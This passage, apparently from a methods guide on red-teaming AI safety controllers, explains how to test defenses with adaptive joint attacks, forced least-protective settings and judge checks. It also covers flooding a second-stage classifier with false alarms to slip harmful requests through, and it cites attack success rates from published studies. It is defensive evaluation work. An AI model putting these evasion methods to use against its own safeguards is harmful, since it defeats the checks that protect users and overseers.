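**To measure the estimator's error**, the tester should replay the attack's candidates with the controller forced to its least protective output and keep those that produce the harmful result. This excludes harmless requests, for which a low score is correct. The estimator's miss rate is the share of the remaining, dangerous candidates that it scores as safe. For a cascade, the tester should also record whether the gate missed each successful attack or sent it to the second check, which then missed it. Cunningham and colleagues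 did not publish this detail for the vulnerabilities that attackers found in their cascades.

### Attacking the whole system

The joint attack should start as simply as possible. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to optimize against the full defense and add terms to the objective only when necessary. The final result already depends on the controller's decision, so a search that aims only for the harmful result may get past every layer. The search can stall if the gate returns the same refusal for every early candidate. The tester can then add a term that rewards a lower risk score and try several weights for it.

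Tramèr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks were sometimes less effective than methods that only queried the system, so testers should try more than one search method. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, and that companies give human attackers details of every defense in the system.

*SecInfer* is a good partial example because Liu and colleagues aimed six attacks at specific components. One tried to stop the model from reasoning step by step, three used text optimized to corrupt as many of the five answers as possible, and two targeted the judge. These attacks succeeded up to 82% of the time without the defense and at most 6% with it.

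The result is encouraging, but the attack search could have been stronger. Four of the six attacks relied on GCG, the gradient search that Nasr and colleagues considered unreliable. The attack on both the main model and the judge optimized its text for the judge first and then for the main model, instead of for both at once. Liu and colleagues also did not test the system with the judge forced to pick a corrupted answer whenever one was available, which would have shown how much the system depends on the judge. They name stronger adaptive attacks as future work and report one clear weakness. When the attacker's task was the same type as the user's, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the defense reduced attack success only from 90% to 79%.

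### A worked evaluation

Suppose the developer of the image generator described earlier obtains these invented results.

| Controller | Attacks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Tuned to the system without the controller | 60% |
| Active | Static set | 17% |
| Active | Joint attack | 52% |
| Forced to its least protective output | Tuned to this configuration | 65% |

When attackers tune their methods to each configuration, the controller lowers attack success by only 8 percentage points, from 60% to 52%, so the claim that success is at most 20% is false. Using only the top two rows, the developer would conclude that the controller lowers attack success by 43 points and that the claim holds. The other 35 points came from testing the controller with attacks that nobody had designed to defeat it.

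The last row is worse than the first, so users have less protection with a completely misled controller than with no controller, and the return-to-baseline objection fails for this system. The controller may have taken over work that the underlying safeguard used to do, or its weakest correction may push some pictures toward unsafe content. To find the cause, the designers can examine the goals that succeed only when the controller is present.

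The joint attack falls 13 points short of the forced result. Either text that fools this controller tends to spoil the attack, which would be real protection, or the search was not good enough. A longer search, or one by a different team, would help show which explanation is right. Until then, a cautious developer would plan for 65%. That figure could also rise, because the search behind it may have missed stronger attacks.

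Testing the defense with a perfect estimator would show what to repair. If attacks still succeeded 30% of the time, the estimator's errors would account for up to 22 of the 52 points, and reducing the remaining 30 would require a stronger or better-timed intervention.

The 8-point benefit also needs an error range. If the testers used separate samples of 200 goals for each configuration, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 10 points either way, so the controller might have no benefit. With 1,000 goals each, the margin would be about 4 points. Using the same goals for both configurations usually narrows the margin further.

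The choice of attacks can inflate a defense's apparent benefit. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used a fixed library of 30 existing attacks and allowed five attempts per harmful request. When the attacks ran in order of their past success rates, they succeeded on 77% of requests to GPT-5.2 without an added defense and on 19% with Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, an apparent benefit of 58 percentage points. The researchers then had a language model rank the attacks for each request and adjusted the ranking according to what had worked on earlier requests. The attacks then succeeded on 79.8% of requests without the classifier and 34.6% with it, a benefit of 45 points.

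Only the order of the attacks had changed. Nobody rewrote them to evade Llama Guard, so the 34.6% does not come from a fully adaptive attack either. But the result shows that a tester can overstate a defense's benefit just by using a small attack budget on the wrong attacks.

### Confirming that the harm is real

An 8-point difference is smaller than the error rates of many automated judges. A judge that misclassifies outputs from one configuration more often than the other could create or hide the difference. The judge should therefore be unlike the controller's own estimator, and people with enough subject expertise should check its verdicts without knowing which configuration produced each output.

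Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand. In a larger test, people may be able to check only a sample, which should include apparent failures as well as successes. Suppose a judge marks 520 of 1,000 outputs as harmful. People confirm 90% of a random sample of those and find that 5% of a random sample of the other 480 are harmful. The corrected total is 468 + 24 = 492, or about 49%. The tester needs a separate correction for each configuration, because the judge's error rates may differ between them.

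### Provoking false alarms and extra cost

The benign refusal rate measures how often a controller blocks harmless requests when nobody is trying to trigger it. A separate test should measure how many ordinary tasks fail, and how much the others slow down, when attackers add text to harmless documents or requests to trigger the controller.

*SecInfer* shows why measuring attack success alone is insufficient. In news classification, the system's accuracy was 86% without an attack, 52% under an attack without access to the hidden prompts, and 3% under an attack with access. Both attacks counted as failures because neither got the system to perform the attacker's task, but users would still have received many wrong classifications.

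The same test should look for inputs that maximize computation. In the final cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe, about 5.5% of ordinary traffic reached the more computationally intensive second-stage classifier. If an attacker supplied 5% of all traffic and all of it triggered the second stage, that share would rise to 0.95 × 5.5% + 5%, or about 10.2%, and the second stage's computation would nearly double. This may be tolerable for a defense that uses so little computation, but it would matter more if the second check were a large reasoning model.

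Testers also need to know what happens when the second check is overloaded. If the software makes requests wait, the attacker has slowed the service. If it lets them through unchecked, the attacker can use a flood of false alarms to get a harmful request past the defense.

### Sanity checks and repeated trials

An attacker with more attempts, knowledge or access should do at least as well as one with less, apart from chance. If success drops when the attacker gains any of these, the attack or the measurement is probably faulty. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps. If success increases, the search had not finished. They add that few realistic threat models would allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000.

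The results for each configuration also help check the others. The joint attack should succeed at least as often as the static set, and the attack on the forced controller at least as often as the joint attack. In the worked example, the rates of 17%, 52% and 65% are in the expected order. If the joint attack had reached 70%, then either the attack on the forced controller was too weak or the forced output was not the least protective one.

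Many controllers protect models that produce a different answer each time, and some controllers are random themselves. Carlini and colleagues recommend first confirming that the attack works with the randomness fixed, then gradually restoring the randomness. Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 58.4% for one random image defense and 56.4% with its random draws fixed, so the randomness contributed little. For a generative system, testers should run each final attack several times and report both the average success rate and the chance of at least one success within the permitted attempts.

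Repeated attempts at one goal do not count as separate goals. Running the same prompt ten times measures how reliable that prompt is, but provides little information about the other goals on the list.

When a test records no successes, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on the true rate. If each independent trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

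(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The limit is about 5% with 60 trials and about 1% with 300. Maiorano reports slightly wider limits of 6% and 1% for the same numbers of trials because he calculates the intervals differently.

The rule applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but an attacker searching deliberately might find it. The trials also have to be independent, and the queries within one adaptive search are not, because each builds on earlier results. If testers run one 800-query search on each of 30 unrelated goals, *n* is 30 rather than 24,000, and the upper limit of about 10% applies only to searches of that kind and length.

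### Objections

**Cost.** This protocol requires several attack campaigns instead of one, which a small team may not be able to afford. Testers can save money by starting with the forced controller, which makes the system simpler to attack because the search no longer has to deal with the estimator. If attacks in this setting succeed rarely enough to support the claim, the developer can skip the more difficult joint attack, but the tests for false alarms and cost are still necessary. If a simple attack breaks the complete system, the claim has failed and the team can stop testing.

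Selecting existing attacks carefully also helps with early screening. In the tests with Llama Guard, the ranking that used feedback raised success from 19% to 34.6% and used about a fifth fewer tokens on the attacks themselves, though choosing the order took extra tokens. Developers can save outside testers time by providing working code. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as evaluating them. A developer who still lacks the resources for a thorough test can make a narrower claim, such as that the system stopped a named set of existing attacks.

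**Disclosure.** Explaining a defense to testers and publishing successful attacks could help criminals. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that withholding their method would be more dangerous, because developers would keep releasing defenses that only seem robust. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses before submitting their paper and offered them the code or examples needed to check the attacks.

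Companies should release less about their defenses than researchers do. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to release their code and trained models, whereas McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to release their safeguards, because attackers could practice on them. A company can give testers full access under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the threat model, the testers' effort and the success rates while withholding working attacks. Outsiders cannot then verify the results themselves, but an independent organization with access to the attacks could do so for them.

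Testing can end with a claim about a stated attacker and budget, but not with a proof that no attack exists, because a stronger attacker might always succeed where the last one failed. The testers should choose their stopping rule in advance. They might stop when the attacks reliably find planted weaknesses, and when neither a doubled budget nor a fresh team raises the success rate by more than a few percentage points.

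The forced-output test also limits one part of the regress, because no future attack on the estimator can make the controller more lenient than its most lenient setting. If the developer adds a guard to protect the controller, testers should treat the two as a single system and repeat the joint attack. Nasr and colleagues also warn designers against optimizing defenses against published attacks.

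### When to retest

A robustness result applies to the version of the system that the testers froze. They should retest when the developer changes the protected model, the estimator, a threshold, the schedule, the routing rules or the underlying safeguard. A new protected model requires retesting even if the controller's code stays the same, because a probe reads that model's activations and an intervention may affect its answers differently. A change in ordinary traffic also requires retesting if the developer set a threshold to flag a fixed share of that traffic.

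Events outside the company can also make a result out of date, such as a successful attack on a similar defense, a new search method, a more capable attacking model or a sharp fall in the cost of an attack. Even without such an event, the developer needs to set an expiry date for the claim, because nobody can be sure of hearing about every new attack. How soon the claim should expire depends on how serious the harm would be and how quickly attack methods are improving.

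Replaying the attacks from the last test helps catch old weaknesses that have returned, but it is only another static test. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, adding Llama Guard moved the attack with the best past record out of the top ten, and the attack that had ranked seventh became the most effective. The attackers therefore need time to study each new version of the controller and design attacks for it. A small change may require only a short search at first, starting with the forced controller and the component that changed. If attack success rises by more than chance would explain, the developer should withdraw the old claim and run the full protocol again.
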